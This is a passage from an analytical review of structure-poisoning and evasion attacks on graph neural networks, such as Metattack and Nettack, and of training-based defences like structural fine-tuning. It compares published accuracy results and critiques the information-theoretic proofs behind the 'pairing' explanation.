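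The bound doesn't guarantee accuracy, because enough noise would obscure the useful signal and make any two outputs similar. It also assumes that the model uses the same weights on both graphs, so it applies to evasion attacks rather than poisoning attacks.

In Ai and colleagues' own tests with a 20% Metattack, NoisyGCN reached 74.5% accuracy on Cora and 69.8% on Citeseer, compared with 64.2% and 59.6% for an ordinary GCN. These gains are much larger than the gain from noisy attributes, even though NoisyGCN receives the original $X$ together with $A'$. Counting its noisy hidden values as replacement attributes for the next layer would mean that almost any change inside a GNN breaks the pairing. Ai and colleagues already use the idea broadly, since they include defences that repair the structure and leave the attributes alone.

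Noise can also be harmful. On Pubmed, NoisyGCN reached only 56.5% under the same attack, compared with 80.1% for the ordinary GCN. Neither explanation predicts such a large loss, although a poorly chosen noise level might account for it.

Results on Polblogs give some further support to regularisation, because its blogs have no real attributes for an attacker to exploit. Under a 25% Metattack, Ennadir and colleagues added noise to a GCN already defended by GNNGuard, which prunes suspicious edges, and accuracy rose from 64.7% to 65.8%. Adding noise to a defended GIN raised accuracy from 82.7% to 83.6%. Both gains are small, but similar in size to some of those on Cora.

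### Other attributes for the same nodes

Entirely different attributes provide a better test than slightly noisy ones, which are still close to those the attacker used. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) used language models to turn each node's text into an embedding. They trained GNNs on the altered graphs with eight sets of these embeddings and, for comparison, with simpler attributes such as Cora's word vectors. The attackers didn't know which model the victim used and presumably used the simpler attributes to choose which edges to change.

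The attacks still worked. Nettack changed five edges for each target node, and all the targets had more than ten edges. On Cora, this lowered a GCN's accuracy on the targets, relative to its clean accuracy, by 32.0% with word vectors and by 20.6% to 31.9% with the eight sets of embeddings.

Other comparisons were less favourable to the embeddings. When Ma and colleagues tested a GAT on a citation network of papers from 2023 or later, Nettack caused a larger relative loss with six of the eight sets of embeddings than with the simpler attributes. With a 20% Metattack on Pubmed, a GCN's accuracy fell by 14.0% with the simpler attributes and by 16.9% with embeddings from LLaMA-2, a language model with seven billion parameters. The drop was 8.8% with TAPE, which encodes both the original text and explanations written by a language model.

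Much of the harm may come from cross-class edges, which would explain why these attacks also harm attributes they were not built for. An edge between two papers on different topics remains cross-class however a model represents their text, and any good set of attributes will also represent those two papers as dissimilar.

Where the embeddings reduced the damage, the reason may be that the attack was built for different attributes. Ma and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the quality of the embeddings, which encode more information about the labels and the graph structure. Better attributes could help a model withstand any attack, including one built for them.

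Attacks that use no attributes can also be harmful. Structack, which uses none, did about three quarters as much damage as Metattack on Cora, but almost no damage on Citeseer. Knowing the attributes may therefore matter a great deal on some graphs, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

### How to separate pairing from regularisation

An experiment could measure the pairwise effect without adding any noise. Researchers could divide Cora's vocabulary at random into two halves, which would give every paper two sets of attributes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, of similar quality. They would run Metattack once with each set, using the same budget, to produce the structures $A'_1$ and $A'_2$. They would then train GCNs on all four combinations of attributes and structure. If $a(X_i,A'_j)$ is the accuracy with attributes $X_i$ and structure $A'_j$, the pairwise effect is

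$$E = \tfrac12\big[a(X_1,A'_2) + a(X_2,A'_1) - a(X_1,A'_1) - a(X_2,A'_2)\big].$$

If the matched pairs give accuracies of 68% and 70%, and the mismatched pairs give 73% and 74%, then $E$ is 4.5 points. Each set of attributes and each structure appears once in a matched pair and once in a mismatched pair, so differences in their overall quality cancel out. If only the general harm from cross-class edges mattered, $E$ would be close to zero. Repeating the random division many times would show how much the result depends on which words are in each half.

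A second test would show why noise helps. Researchers would add noise to the attributes once, save the result as $X'$, and rerun the attack using $X'$, so that the new structure is built for the noisy attributes. Most of the benefit of noise should disappear if it came from breaking the pairing between structure and attributes, but remain if it came from regularisation. The noise would have to be large enough to change which edges Metattack chooses, or the new attack would be almost the same as the old one.

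The same noise could also be tested against DICE, an attack that uses labels but no attributes. A similar gain there would favour regularisation as the explanation. So would finding that the gain disappears when other regularisers, such as dropout and weight decay, are carefully tuned.

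## Which attributes and graphs make an attack more effective?

The same attack can do very different amounts of harm to different graphs, or to one graph with different attributes. Three properties might explain this: how much information the attributes contain about the labels, how attributes and edges depend on each other within a class, and how homophilic the graph is.

### Attributes that reveal more about the labels

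Ma and colleagues combined their eight ways of embedding a node's text with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE), for a total of 24 victim models. They attacked Cora, Pubmed, part of ogbn-products, and part of Tape-arxiv23, a citation network of papers from 2023 or later. Three of their attacks targeted single nodes, and three (Metattack, DICE and PGA) were designed to lower accuracy across the graph. They trained each GNN on 10% of the altered graph's nodes. As a baseline, they used simple attributes such as word vectors.

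One of the eight methods, TAPE, asks GPT-3.5 to explain each text and guess its label, then fine-tunes a smaller language model on the results. The table gives a GCN's accuracy, in per cent, before and after a 20% Metattack:

| Graph | Simple attributes, clean | Simple attributes, attacked | TAPE, clean | TAPE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 74.6 | 81.7 | 78.0 |
| Pubmed | 86.2 | 74.1 | 93.1 | 84.9 |
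| ogbn-products | 66.0 | 63.8 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 74.5 | 71.3 |

TAPE's lead under attack was largest on ogbn-products, at 20.5 points, but TAPE already led by 19.9 points on the clean graph. Cora gives better evidence of protection, because the two sets of attributes performed almost equally well before the attack and TAPE was 3.4 points better after it.

To explain the differences, Ma and colleagues measured four properties of each set of attributes on Pubmed:

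- Embedding homophily is the share of a node's nearest neighbours in the embedding space that have its label.
- Embedding–label information is an estimate of the mutual information between embeddings and labels.
- Embedding–structure information is a similar estimate for embeddings and local properties of the graph, such as a node's degree.
- Neighbour consistency is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings at the two ends of an edge.

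They conclude that the language-model embeddings are robust because they encode more about both labels and structure. They don't report correlations, but their figures for the nine sets of attributes are enough to calculate them. In the next table, a positive rank correlation means that accuracy fell by a smaller proportion under a 20% Metattack when the attributes had more of the property.

| Property | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
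|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding homophily | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Embedding–label information | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Embedding–structure information | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Neighbour consistency | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

With only nine sets, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Only two of the twelve correlations are above that level, both for the GCN, and the same two properties have the weakest correlations for the GAT. The LLaMA-2 embeddings had the fourth-highest score for label information, but the GCN lost the largest share of its accuracy with them.

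The scores for label information are also hard to interpret, because they can't be proportional to $I(X;Y)$ for the whole attribute vector. TAPE's score is 50 times that of the simple attributes, and a label with three classes contains at most 1.58 bits. If the scores were proportional, the simple attributes would contain at most about 0.03 bits about the label and be nearly useless, but 76% of a node's nearest neighbours by simple attributes share its label. The scores may still rank the embeddings roughly.

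The measures of structure have other problems. Embedding–structure information records how many links a node has but not which nodes it links to, so it captures little of how attributes and edges are paired. Neighbour consistency can be high because an embedding method gives all texts similar embeddings. With ModernBert, it was 99.6% on the clean graph and 99.5% after Metattack, so the edges Metattack added must have joined papers whose embeddings were nearly as similar as those of papers that cite each other.

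To vary label information more directly, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one language model, E5-Large, on training data that contained between 0% and 100% test data. They then attacked GNNs that used its embeddings of Tape-arxiv23 as node attributes. More leaked data raised accuracy with and without an attack, but the relative loss, or the share of accuracy that the attack destroyed, stayed largely unchanged.

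The benefit of good attributes also depends on the GNN. On Pubmed, a 20% Metattack reduced accuracy by 8.8% for a GCN with TAPE embeddings, but by only 0.4% for GraphSAGE with the same embeddings. With simple attributes, accuracy fell by 14.0% for the GCN and 6.1% for GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours, so it can still use informative attributes when the neighbourhood is misleading.

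### Do the embeddings help by breaking the pairing?

The attackers presumably used the simple attributes to choose their edges, so the embeddings might also have helped by breaking the pairing between edges and attributes. The results for DICE provide a check, because it chooses edges using only the labels and so doesn't pair them with any attributes. If breaking the pairing mattered, the embeddings should have reduced the damage more under Metattack than under DICE.

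The table gives the share of its accuracy that a GCN lost, in per cent. The embedding columns are averages over all eight sets.

| Graph | Metattack 20%, simple attributes | Metattack 20%, embeddings | DICE 40%, simple attributes | DICE 40%, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7.9 | 5.8 | 15.3 | 11.5 |
| Pubmed | 14.0 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| ogbn-products | 3.3 | 2.1 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 11.6 |

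The embeddings reduced the loss by about a quarter on Cora under both attacks. They helped more against DICE on Pubmed and ogbn-products, and more against Metattack on Tape-arxiv23. The reduction averaged about 30% across the four graphs for each attack. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ in budget and method, but it gives no sign that breaking the pairing made better attributes much more helpful.

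### Shuffling attributes within a class

Attributes and edges can also match closely in a graph that no one has attacked. Two papers on the same topic are more likely to cite each other if they also use the same unusual words. To remove such matches, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution*, shuffled attributes among nodes of the same class. In a citation graph, each paper might receive the word vector of another paper on its topic, but the labels and edges would stay the same.

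The shuffle doesn't change what attributes alone or edges alone reveal about the labels. As expected, it didn't affect the accuracy of an attributes-only classifier or of label propagation, which uses only edges and known labels. But GNNs became more accurate. GCNII improved on all 12 homophilic graphs, by 4 points on average and by 10 on Cora-Full, a larger version of Cora. Two GNNs of other designs showed similar trends.

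This is probably because averaging over neighbours works best when their errors are independent. Suppose a node has three neighbours in its own class, and each one's words indicate the right topic 80% of the time. A majority vote is right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all use the same misleading words and so are always wrong together.

Lee and colleagues measure this dependence by first subtracting the average attributes of a node's class from the node's own. Let $b_i$ be the average distance from node $i$ to all other nodes after this subtraction, and $d_i$ the average distance to its neighbours. Their measure, class-controlled feature homophily, is

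$$\tilde h_i = \frac{b_i - d_i}{\max(b_i, d_i)}.$$

This measure is positive if neighbours are more alike than their classes would suggest, and zero if their classes fully account for how alike they are. Across 24 benchmark graphs, its graph-level value had an average magnitude of only 0.06, so neighbours were about 6% closer (or further apart) than random nodes.

The theorem concerns a random graph with two classes and a single, normally distributed attribute. After one step of averaging, a simple classifier makes the fewest errors when the dependence is zero, and more as the dependence becomes more strongly positive or negative. Negative dependence increases errors because a node whose attribute is unusually high for its class then has neighbours with unusually low ones. The proof assumes that the number of neighbours grows without limit, but simulations with 20 neighbours per node showed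 the same pattern.

*What Is Missing In Homophily?* (2024) argues that measures of this kind still depend on how often edges join nodes of the same class. In Lee and colleagues' 24 graphs, the correlation between the measure and this frequency was weak (0.29) and not statistically significant. The accuracy gains from shuffling don't rely on the measure in any case.

These results weaken one argument for the pairwise effect. Ai and colleagues took a gain of one to two points from noisy attributes as a sign that the attack depended on the original attributes. But Lee and colleagues got a larger gain by changing the attributes of clean graphs. A structure can add more information about the labels to one set of attributes than to another, equally informative set. For example, if two clues are each right 80% of the time, the second adds 0.18 bits to the first when their errors are independent,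 but nothing when they always err together.

Unlike shuffling within classes, noise also weakens the link between the attributes and the labels. Shuffling within classes helped less when Lee and colleagues swapped the attributes of half the nodes regardless of class.

Shuffling attributes within classes after an attack could test whether the new edges are matched to individual nodes' attributes. The shuffle would break any such match but leave every cross-class edge in place. If it raised accuracy more on the attacked graph than on the clean one, the difference would measure the match. Shuffling isn't a defence, because it requires the labels of the test nodes.

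### Losses on heterophilic graphs

Lee and colleagues also shuffled attributes on 12 graphs with low homophily. GCNII's accuracy rose by only about half a point on average, and it fell steadily on one graph, Roman-Empire. But attacks can be very damaging on such graphs. The table compares a GCN's accuracy under a 20% Metattack on five graphs, all from Ai and colleagues. The last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the attack removed, where chance is one divided by the number of classes.

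| Graph | Edge homophily | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Points lost | Share above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 18.7 | 27% |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 71.7 | 59.6 | 12.1 | 22% |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 86.9 | 80.1 | 6.8 | 13% |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 56.3 | 40.6 | 15.7 | 43% |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 6.9 | 33% |

Homophily poorly predicts how many points a graph loses. Cora and Pubmed have almost the same homophily, but Cora lost nearly three times as many points. The two heterophilic graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, also have nearly equal homophily, but Chameleon lost more than twice as many points. Relative to chance, both heterophilic graphs lost more than any citation network, though two graphs are too few to establish a rule.

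Cross-class edges do less damage than usual on these two graphs because the neighbourhoods are already mixed. With five equally sized classes and cross-class edges spread evenly among them, a neighbour's label at a homophily of 0.23 gives only 0.004 bits of information about a node's own label, compared with about 1.6 bits in a graph like Cora. Adding 20% more edges, all cross-class, would lower homophily from 0.23 to 0.19, about what random placement would give.

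A GCN on such a graph must therefore learn from some other pattern in the neighbourhood, and an edge is harmful if it disturbs that pattern. For example, if class 1 nodes link only to class 2 nodes, another cross-class edge between them would fit the pattern. An edge between two class 1 nodes would be harmful, because having a class 1 neighbour normally indicates that a node belongs to class 2. Fang and colleagues warn that their results on dissimilar neighbours may not extend to heterophilic graphs.

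Duplicate articles may largely explain the pattern on Chameleon. An edge added to one copy of an article makes its neighbourhood differ from the other copy's, whatever classes the edge joins. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Without the duplicates, Platonov and colleagues' GCN was 40.9% accurate on Chameleon, close to the 40.6% that Ai and colleagues measured after the attack. On Squirrel, removing the duplicates made little difference, and the attack also reduced accuracy less than on Chameleon. However, the two teams' clean accuracies differ by six points, so the close match may be a coincidence.

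The number of links may matter too. The labels are bands of traffic, and popular articles probably have more links, so an added edge could mislead a GNN by making an article seem better connected than it is. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* provides some support in its tests on GRAND, a GNN with a built-in defence. With a budget of one edge on Squirrel, the naive baseline, which tends to link its targets to well-connected nodes, caused misclassification in 10.9% of cases. Nettack, FGA, SGA and projected gradient descent did so in 2.0% to 3.5%. But the baseline's standard deviation was also about 11 points, so this evidence is weak.

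### What seeing the attributes is worth to an attacker

If an attack depends on pairing edges with attributes, an attacker who cannot see the attributes should do less damage. Hussain and colleagues tested Structack, which uses only the clean edges, on five graphs with a 5% budget. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent. For Structack, it gives the result of the most harmful of seven versions on each graph.

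| Graph | Clean | Random additions | Structack | DICE | Metattack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 63.8 |
| Cora | 83.4 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Cora-ML | 85.1 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Polblogs | 94.7 | 83.6 | 75.3 | 82.4 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
| Pubmed | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.2 | 83.3 | – | 82.6 |

Metattack lowered accuracy by about two points more than Structack on Citeseer and Cora, and by almost the same amount on Cora-ML. The gap between Structack and projected gradient descent ranged from 7.5 points on Citeseer to zero on Cora-ML.

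These gaps reflect more than the value of the attributes. Metattack and projected gradient descent also use some of the labels, projected gradient descent uses knowledge of the victim model, and the attacks search for edges in different ways. Such differences can matter even when there are no real attributes to use. On Polblogs, where the blogs have none, Structack did 1.7 points more damage than Metattack and 8.0 points more than projected gradient descent. The gaps on Cora are smaller than that, so they could arise without the attributes.

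DICE uses every label but no attributes, so it helps to separate the value of labels from that of attributes. It did less damage than Structack on Cora, Cora-ML and Polblogs. Knowing the labels therefore gives little advantage to an attacker who otherwise picks edges at random.

The value of attributes also depends on how the attacker uses them. On Cora-ML, where Metattack had no real advantage over Structack, Liu and colleagues' surrogate with unaveraged attributes lowered a GCN's accuracy by almost seven points more than GraD did. To measure the value of attributes more cleanly, one could run Metattack twice with the same labels and budget, giving the surrogate real attributes in one run and only unique identifiers in the other.

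### Conditions that change the damage

The table lists the conditions tested so far, the effect to expect from each, and the strength of the evidence.

| Condition | Expected effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes reveal more about the labels | Higher accuracy with and without an attack, and usually a smaller relative loss | Moderate: eight embeddings on four graphs, but results vary with the GNN, and leaking labels did not reduce the relative loss |
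| Informative attributes in a GNN that keeps them separate from the neighbours' average | Very small losses | Moderate: clear for the best embeddings on Pubmed, less so on Cora |
| Attributes differ from those the attacker used | Little extra protection beyond that of better attributes | Weak: an indirect comparison of Metattack and DICE |
| Attributes and edges depend on each other within a class | Lower accuracy on clean homophilic graphs; effect under attack unknown | Strong for clean graphs, none for attacked ones |
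| Low homophily | Large losses relative to chance, with cross-class edges no longer the main cause | Weak: two graphs, one of them heavily affected by duplicates |
| Attacker sees the attributes | More damage on some graphs, such as Citeseer, and little difference on others | Weak: the attacks also differ in their access to labels and in how they search |

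## Does breaking the pairing protect the classifier?

The proof of the pairwise effect has a gap, but a defence built on the idea could still work. Ai and colleagues propose two such defences, both meant to pair the attacked structure $A'$ with replacement attributes $X'$. Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions that $X'$ should meet:

$$I(X';Y) \ge I(X;Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(A';Y|X') > I(A';Y|X).$$

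The attribute condition, on the left, requires the replacement attributes to provide at least as much information about the labels as the originals. The structure condition, on the right, requires the attacked structure to add more information to the replacements than to the originals.

Choosing such attributes directly would require setting 3.9 million numbers for Cora alone. Ai and colleagues instead use the embeddings that a GNN computes while it trains. Their defences therefore change only the training procedure and work with almost any GNN.

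### Structural fine-tuning

Structural fine-tuning first appeared in *SFR-GNN*, as a model of that name. It trains the GNN mostly on attributes and shows it the attacked edges only briefly:

1. Train the GNN with the identity matrix in place of $A'$. Each node then has only its self-loop, so the GNN acts as a features-only classifier. This stage lasts as long as ordinary training would, which was 200 to 400 epochs in *SFR-GNN*.
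2. Build a second set of attributes, $X_{\text{inter}}$. For each training node, pick as many random training nodes from other classes as it has edges, and give it the average of their attributes.
3. Start from the pre-trained weights and train on $A'$ for three to five epochs. The loss combines the usual classification loss with a contrastive loss such as infoNCE. The contrastive part pulls together two embeddings of the same node, one computed from its real attributes and the other from $X_{\text{inter}}$.

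The two embeddings share the structure $A'$ but not the attributes, so making them agree should push the model to learn from the structure. In *SFR-GNN*, Ai and colleagues argue that $X_{\text{inter}}$ contains almost no information about the labels. The model would then learn from $I(A';Y)$ instead of the contaminated $I(A';Y|X)$.

This argument has two weaknesses. With only two classes, attributes that always come from the opposite class reveal a node's label as clearly as attributes from its own class would. An attack can also lower $I(A';Y)$ itself, as in the two-clue example, where it fell from 0.28 to 0.03 bits.

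### Progressive structural training

Progressive structural training has no separate attribute stage and adds the edges of the attacked graph in steps:

1. Divide the training into $T$ stages. Four worked best in Ai and colleagues' tests.
2. In stage $t$, draw a random share $t/T$ of the edges in $A'$, and train on them with the original attributes until the loss stops falling.
3. Carry the weights over to the next stage, which uses a larger share.
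4. Use all the edges of $A'$ in the last stage.

A random sample contains about the same proportion of false edges as the full graph, so this method doesn't filter out the attack. The early stages still weaken the attack, because a node's self-loop counts for more when the node has fewer neighbours. Suppose a training node has four original neighbours and four that the attacker added. In a plain average, the node's own vector has a weight of 1/9 and the added neighbours together have 4/9. With a quarter of the edges, the node has about one neighbour of each kind, so its own vector and the added neighbour each have a weight of 1/3. The first stage therefore falls between training on attributes alone and training on the whole attacked graph.

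### Do the embeddings replace the attributes?

To show that these methods replace the attributes, Ai and colleagues analyse a linear GNN with one layer, whose output is $A'X\Theta$ for a weight matrix $\Theta$. Pre-training on attributes gives the weights $\Theta_P$ and the embeddings $Z_P = X\Theta_P$. Fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta\Theta$, so the final output is

$$Z_F = A'X(\Theta_P + \Delta\Theta) = A'\big(Z_P + X\,\Delta\Theta\big).$$

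The structure now multiplies $Z_P + X\,\Delta\Theta$ instead of $X$, and Ai and colleagues treat this sum as the replacement attributes $X'$. They conclude that the model learns from $I(X';Y)$ and $I(A';Y|X')$, and state in Theorem 4 that $X'$ meets both conditions of Theorem 2.

But $Z_P + X\,\Delta\Theta$ is $X$ multiplied by the final weights. The output of an ordinary GNN trained from scratch on the attacked graph, $A'X\Theta$, can be written the same way, as $A'(X\Theta)$. If having this form broke the pairing, every linear GNN would break it, including the ones that attacks defeat.

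The argument for progressive training has the same problem, and it needs an extra assumption. The embeddings from the previous stage are $Z_{t-1} = A'_{t-1}X\Theta_{t-1}$, where $A'_{t-1}$ contains that stage's edges. If this matrix has an inverse, then

$$Z_t = A'_t\big((A'_{t-1})^{-1}Z_{t-1} + X\,\Delta\Theta\big).$$

The inverse cancels the previous stage's averaging and leaves $X\Theta_{t-1}$, so the expression in brackets is again $X$ times the current weights. The embeddings of one stage therefore do not become the attributes of the next.

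Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse may not exist. For example, it does not exist whenever a sample contains two nodes linked only to each other, because with self-loops their rows in the matrix are identical. Such pairs are likely when a sample keeps only a quarter of Cora's edges.

### Why no such replacement can meet both conditions

Adding the two conditions of Theorem 2 and applying the chain rule to each side gives

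$$I((X',A');Y) > I((X,A');Y).$$

If $X'$ is computed from $X$ and $A'$, the data processing inequality gives the opposite:

$$I((X',A');Y) \le I((X,A');Y).$$

Therefore, no replacement computed only from the attributes and the attacked structure can meet both conditions. This follows from the definitions and needs no assumption about the attack or the GNN.

The two-clue example shows the trade-off. A replacement that combines both clues provides all 0.54 bits that remain after the attack and meets the attribute condition, but the structure then adds no further information. The noisier attribute, which is right only 80% of the time, meets the structure condition but fails the attribute condition.

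The proof in *SFR-GNN* misses this conflict because it applies the paired effect directly to the pre-trained embeddings, so it repeats the error in the proof of that effect. It also uses the lemma outside its scope, since the lemma covers only replacements with as many columns as $X$ and the embeddings in the linear argument usually have far fewer.

Training labels are a possible loophole, because the weights depend on them and the embeddings are therefore not computed from $X$ and $A'$ alone. With 10% of Cora's nodes in the training set, the embeddings could in principle encode 271 labels, or about 760 bits. If $Y$ includes the training nodes, this could be enough to satisfy both conditions. It would not help in practice, because the defender already knows those labels.

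Training labels also help to classify test nodes, since they show which words go with which topics. But an ordinary GCN trains on the same labels. A fair comparison therefore treats the training labels $Y_L$ as known on both sides and measures information about the test labels $Y_U$. The replacement attributes are then computed from $X$, $A'$ and $Y_L$, so

$$I((X',A');Y_U|Y_L) \le I((X,A');Y_U|Y_L).$$

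The same contradiction follows, now for the nodes that matter.

These methods could still help the GNN extract more from its input. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *MLPInit* that a GCN and the features-only network left after removing its edges have weight matrices of the same shape. Pre-training and fine-tuning therefore adjust the same set of weights, and ordinary training could in principle reach the same final values. The finished model is still a GCN with the same inputs, so any gain must come from the weight values that training finds.

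### Accuracy on the small graphs

Both methods restore most of the accuracy that Metattack removes. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent on clean graphs and under a 20% Metattack, averaged over ten runs:

| Graph | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Fine-tuning, clean | Fine-tuning, attacked | Progressive, clean | Progressive, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.9 | 64.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
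| Citeseer | 71.7 | 59.6 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 69.8 |
| Pubmed | 86.9 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 84.8 |

On Cora, fine-tuning recovered 15.2 of the 18.7 points lost and progressive training 16.9, while adding noise to the attributes had recovered only 1.5. Both methods also helped against GraD. At a 20% rate on Cora, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 73.2% to 79.6%, and progressive training raised it to 77.4%.

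Part of the gain on Citeseer is unrelated to the attack, since fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the clean graph, where there was no harmful pairing to break. Fine-tuning also narrowed the differences between models. Under the 20% attack, the accuracy of GCN, SGC, GAT and APPNP ranged from 53.4% to 67.6% with ordinary training and from 73.5% to 74.3% with fine-tuning.

Ai and colleagues also applied the methods to GNNs that already had defences. The largest gain came from fine-tuning NoisyGCN on Pubmed, which raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 79.5%, still slightly below an ordinary GCN without any defence. Progressive training made EvenNet about 2.5 points less accurate on Citeseer, with or without an attack. Ai and colleagues suggest that sampling removes the two-step neighbours EvenNet relies on. This is plausible because a two-step path needs both of its edges, and sampling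 a quarter of the edges keeps only about one such path in 16.

The two papers attribute some of the results to different methods. In *SFR-GNN*, fine-tuning reaches 81.1% on Cora under the 20% attack. The later paper gives this figure, with the same standard deviation, for progressive training, and 79.4% for fine-tuning.

The same thing happens with the heterophilic graphs. The table gives accuracy in per cent under Metattack:

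| Method and paper | Chameleon, 0% | Chameleon, 10% | Chameleon, 20% | Squirrel, 0% | Squirrel, 10% | Squirrel, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, *SFR-GNN* | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 38.1 | 37.4 |
| Progressive, later paper | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 38.1 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuning, later paper | 55.6 | 51.4 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 34.7 |

Six identical figures are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the papers probably has the wrong label. *SFR-GNN* presents these figures as evidence that fine-tuning is robust on heterophilic graphs, while the later paper argues that fine-tuning does worse there because such graphs depend more on structure, which the pre-training ignores. If the later labels are correct, fine-tuning barely helped on Squirrel, where an ordinary GCN reached 34.3% under the 20% attack.

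### Accuracy on the large graphs

On ogbn-arxiv, Ai and colleagues compared the methods with two defences that Geisler and colleagues had also tested, Soft Medoid GDC and Soft Median GDC. Both replace the average over neighbours with a robust version in which outlying neighbours count for little. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PRBCD:

| Model | Clean | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
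| GCN | 66.9 | 54.8 | 34.6 | 29.5 |
| GCN with fine-tuning | 67.0 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 41.5 |
| GCN with progressive training | 63.8 | 58.4 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| Soft Medoid GDC | 57.5 | 52.2 | 48.0 | 45.4 |
| Soft Median GDC | 64.1 | 56.9 | 47.1 | 40.8 |

Fine-tuning was the most accurate at budgets of 1% and 5%. At 10%, Soft Medoid GDC did best, but it was more than nine points less accurate than a GCN on the clean graph. The fine-tuning here didn't use the contrastive loss, which *SFR-GNN* leaves out on large graphs because it needs too much memory.

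At higher budgets, none of these models is accurate enough to justify using the attacked edges. Han and colleagues' features-only network reached 56.3% on ogbn-arxiv, nearly 11 points more than the best model in the table at a 10% budget. On ogbn-products, it reached 62.6%, while fine-tuning fell to 59.6% at a 5% budget and 54.2% at 10%. These results come from two papers, and Han and colleagues' GCN was about 3.5 points more accurate than Ai and colleagues' on the clean ogbn-arxiv graph. That difference is too small to explain the gap at 10%.

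Structural fine-tuning starts from this kind of features-only classifier, so on the heavily attacked ogbn-arxiv graph, fine-tuning probably made the model worse than it had been before training on any edges.

Other models may do better. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports 61.2% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv for its own model, RUNG, under a 10% PRBCD attack. An ordinary GCN kept 41.8% accuracy in that test, compared with 29.5% in Ai and colleagues' test, so the attack on RUNG was probably weaker and the results are not directly comparable.

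Ai and colleagues tested every model on the same ready-made attacked versions of the large graphs. PRBCD is therefore unlikely to have targeted EvenNet directly, which had seemed a possible reason for EvenNet's steep fall on ogbn-arxiv. The attack also did not adapt to the new training methods. As far as Ai and colleagues describe them, the Metattack and GraD attacks did not adapt either, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* warns that such tests overstate robustness.

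### Ablations

In *SFR-GNN*, Ai and colleagues removed parts of structural fine-tuning. Removing the contrastive loss lowered accuracy at every attack rate. Removing the whole fine-tuning stage left a features-only classifier, which had the lowest accuracy. So on the small graphs, the attacked edges still provided useful information.

Ai and colleagues also replaced $X_{\text{inter}}$ with other ways of altering the graph, such as dropping nodes, removing edges, hiding attributes or using the attributes of random nodes. All gave lower accuracy. Attributes from other classes therefore seem to help, but these results don't establish why. They might help by breaking the pairing, or because the contrastive loss makes additional use of the training labels.

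None of these variants separates the benefit of pre-training from that of stopping early. Testing the pre-trained weights on the attacked graph without fine-tuning would help. Han and colleagues did this on clean graphs, using weights trained on node attributes alone. On ogbn-products, adding the edges at prediction time raised accuracy from 62.6% to 71.1%. On ogbn-arxiv, it made no difference for a GCN but raised GraphSAGE's accuracy from 56.0% to 62.9%.

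### Training speed

Both methods are fast, mainly because they skip the slow checks that many defences run on each edge. On Cora, *SFR-GNN* reports 1.1 milliseconds per epoch for fine-tuning, compared with 3.2 for NoisyGCN and 10.4 for SimP-GCN, a defence that compares the attributes of nodes. An ordinary GCN was about as fast as fine-tuning on this graph.

The speed advantage over an ordinary GCN appears on large graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, the GCN completed 9.2 epochs per second, progressive training 15.1 and fine-tuning 18.8. Han and colleagues found that in one GCN layer on this graph, combining neighbours took 1,029 milliseconds per training step, while multiplying by the weights took 1.4. Both methods are faster because they combine neighbours less. Pre-training on attributes avoids nearly all of that work, and early progressive stages avoid some of it by using fewer edges.

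Han and colleagues had proposed the same basic method two years before *SFR-GNN*, purely to save time. They trained a features-only network, copied its weights into a GNN and fine-tuned the GNN on the graph. On ogbn-arxiv, this brought a GCN to its usual accuracy 1.9 times as fast. It also often improved accuracy on unattacked graphs.

### Early stopping as a rival explanation

Ai and colleagues tested one to 15 epochs of fine-tuning and found that three to five worked best. The model learned too little from the structure in fewer than three epochs, and after more than five the attack began to poison it.

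The pairing explanation doesn't predict this limit. In the linear argument, the embeddings replace the attributes however long the fine-tuning lasts. A simpler explanation is early stopping, or ending training before the model fits misleading details in its data. The pre-trained weights come from attributes that the attacker has not touched, and a few epochs on $A'$ cannot change them much.

*SFR-GNN* contains a version of this explanation. Ai and colleagues split the output of the fine-tuned linear model into two parts:

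$$A'X(\Theta_P+\Delta\Theta) = A'Z_P + A'X\,\Delta\Theta.$$

They note that the last term is what an ordinary victim GNN would compute with the weights $\Delta\Theta$, so the attack can still affect it. They add the contrastive loss to limit this effect, but stopping after a few epochs also limits it by keeping $\Delta\Theta$ small.

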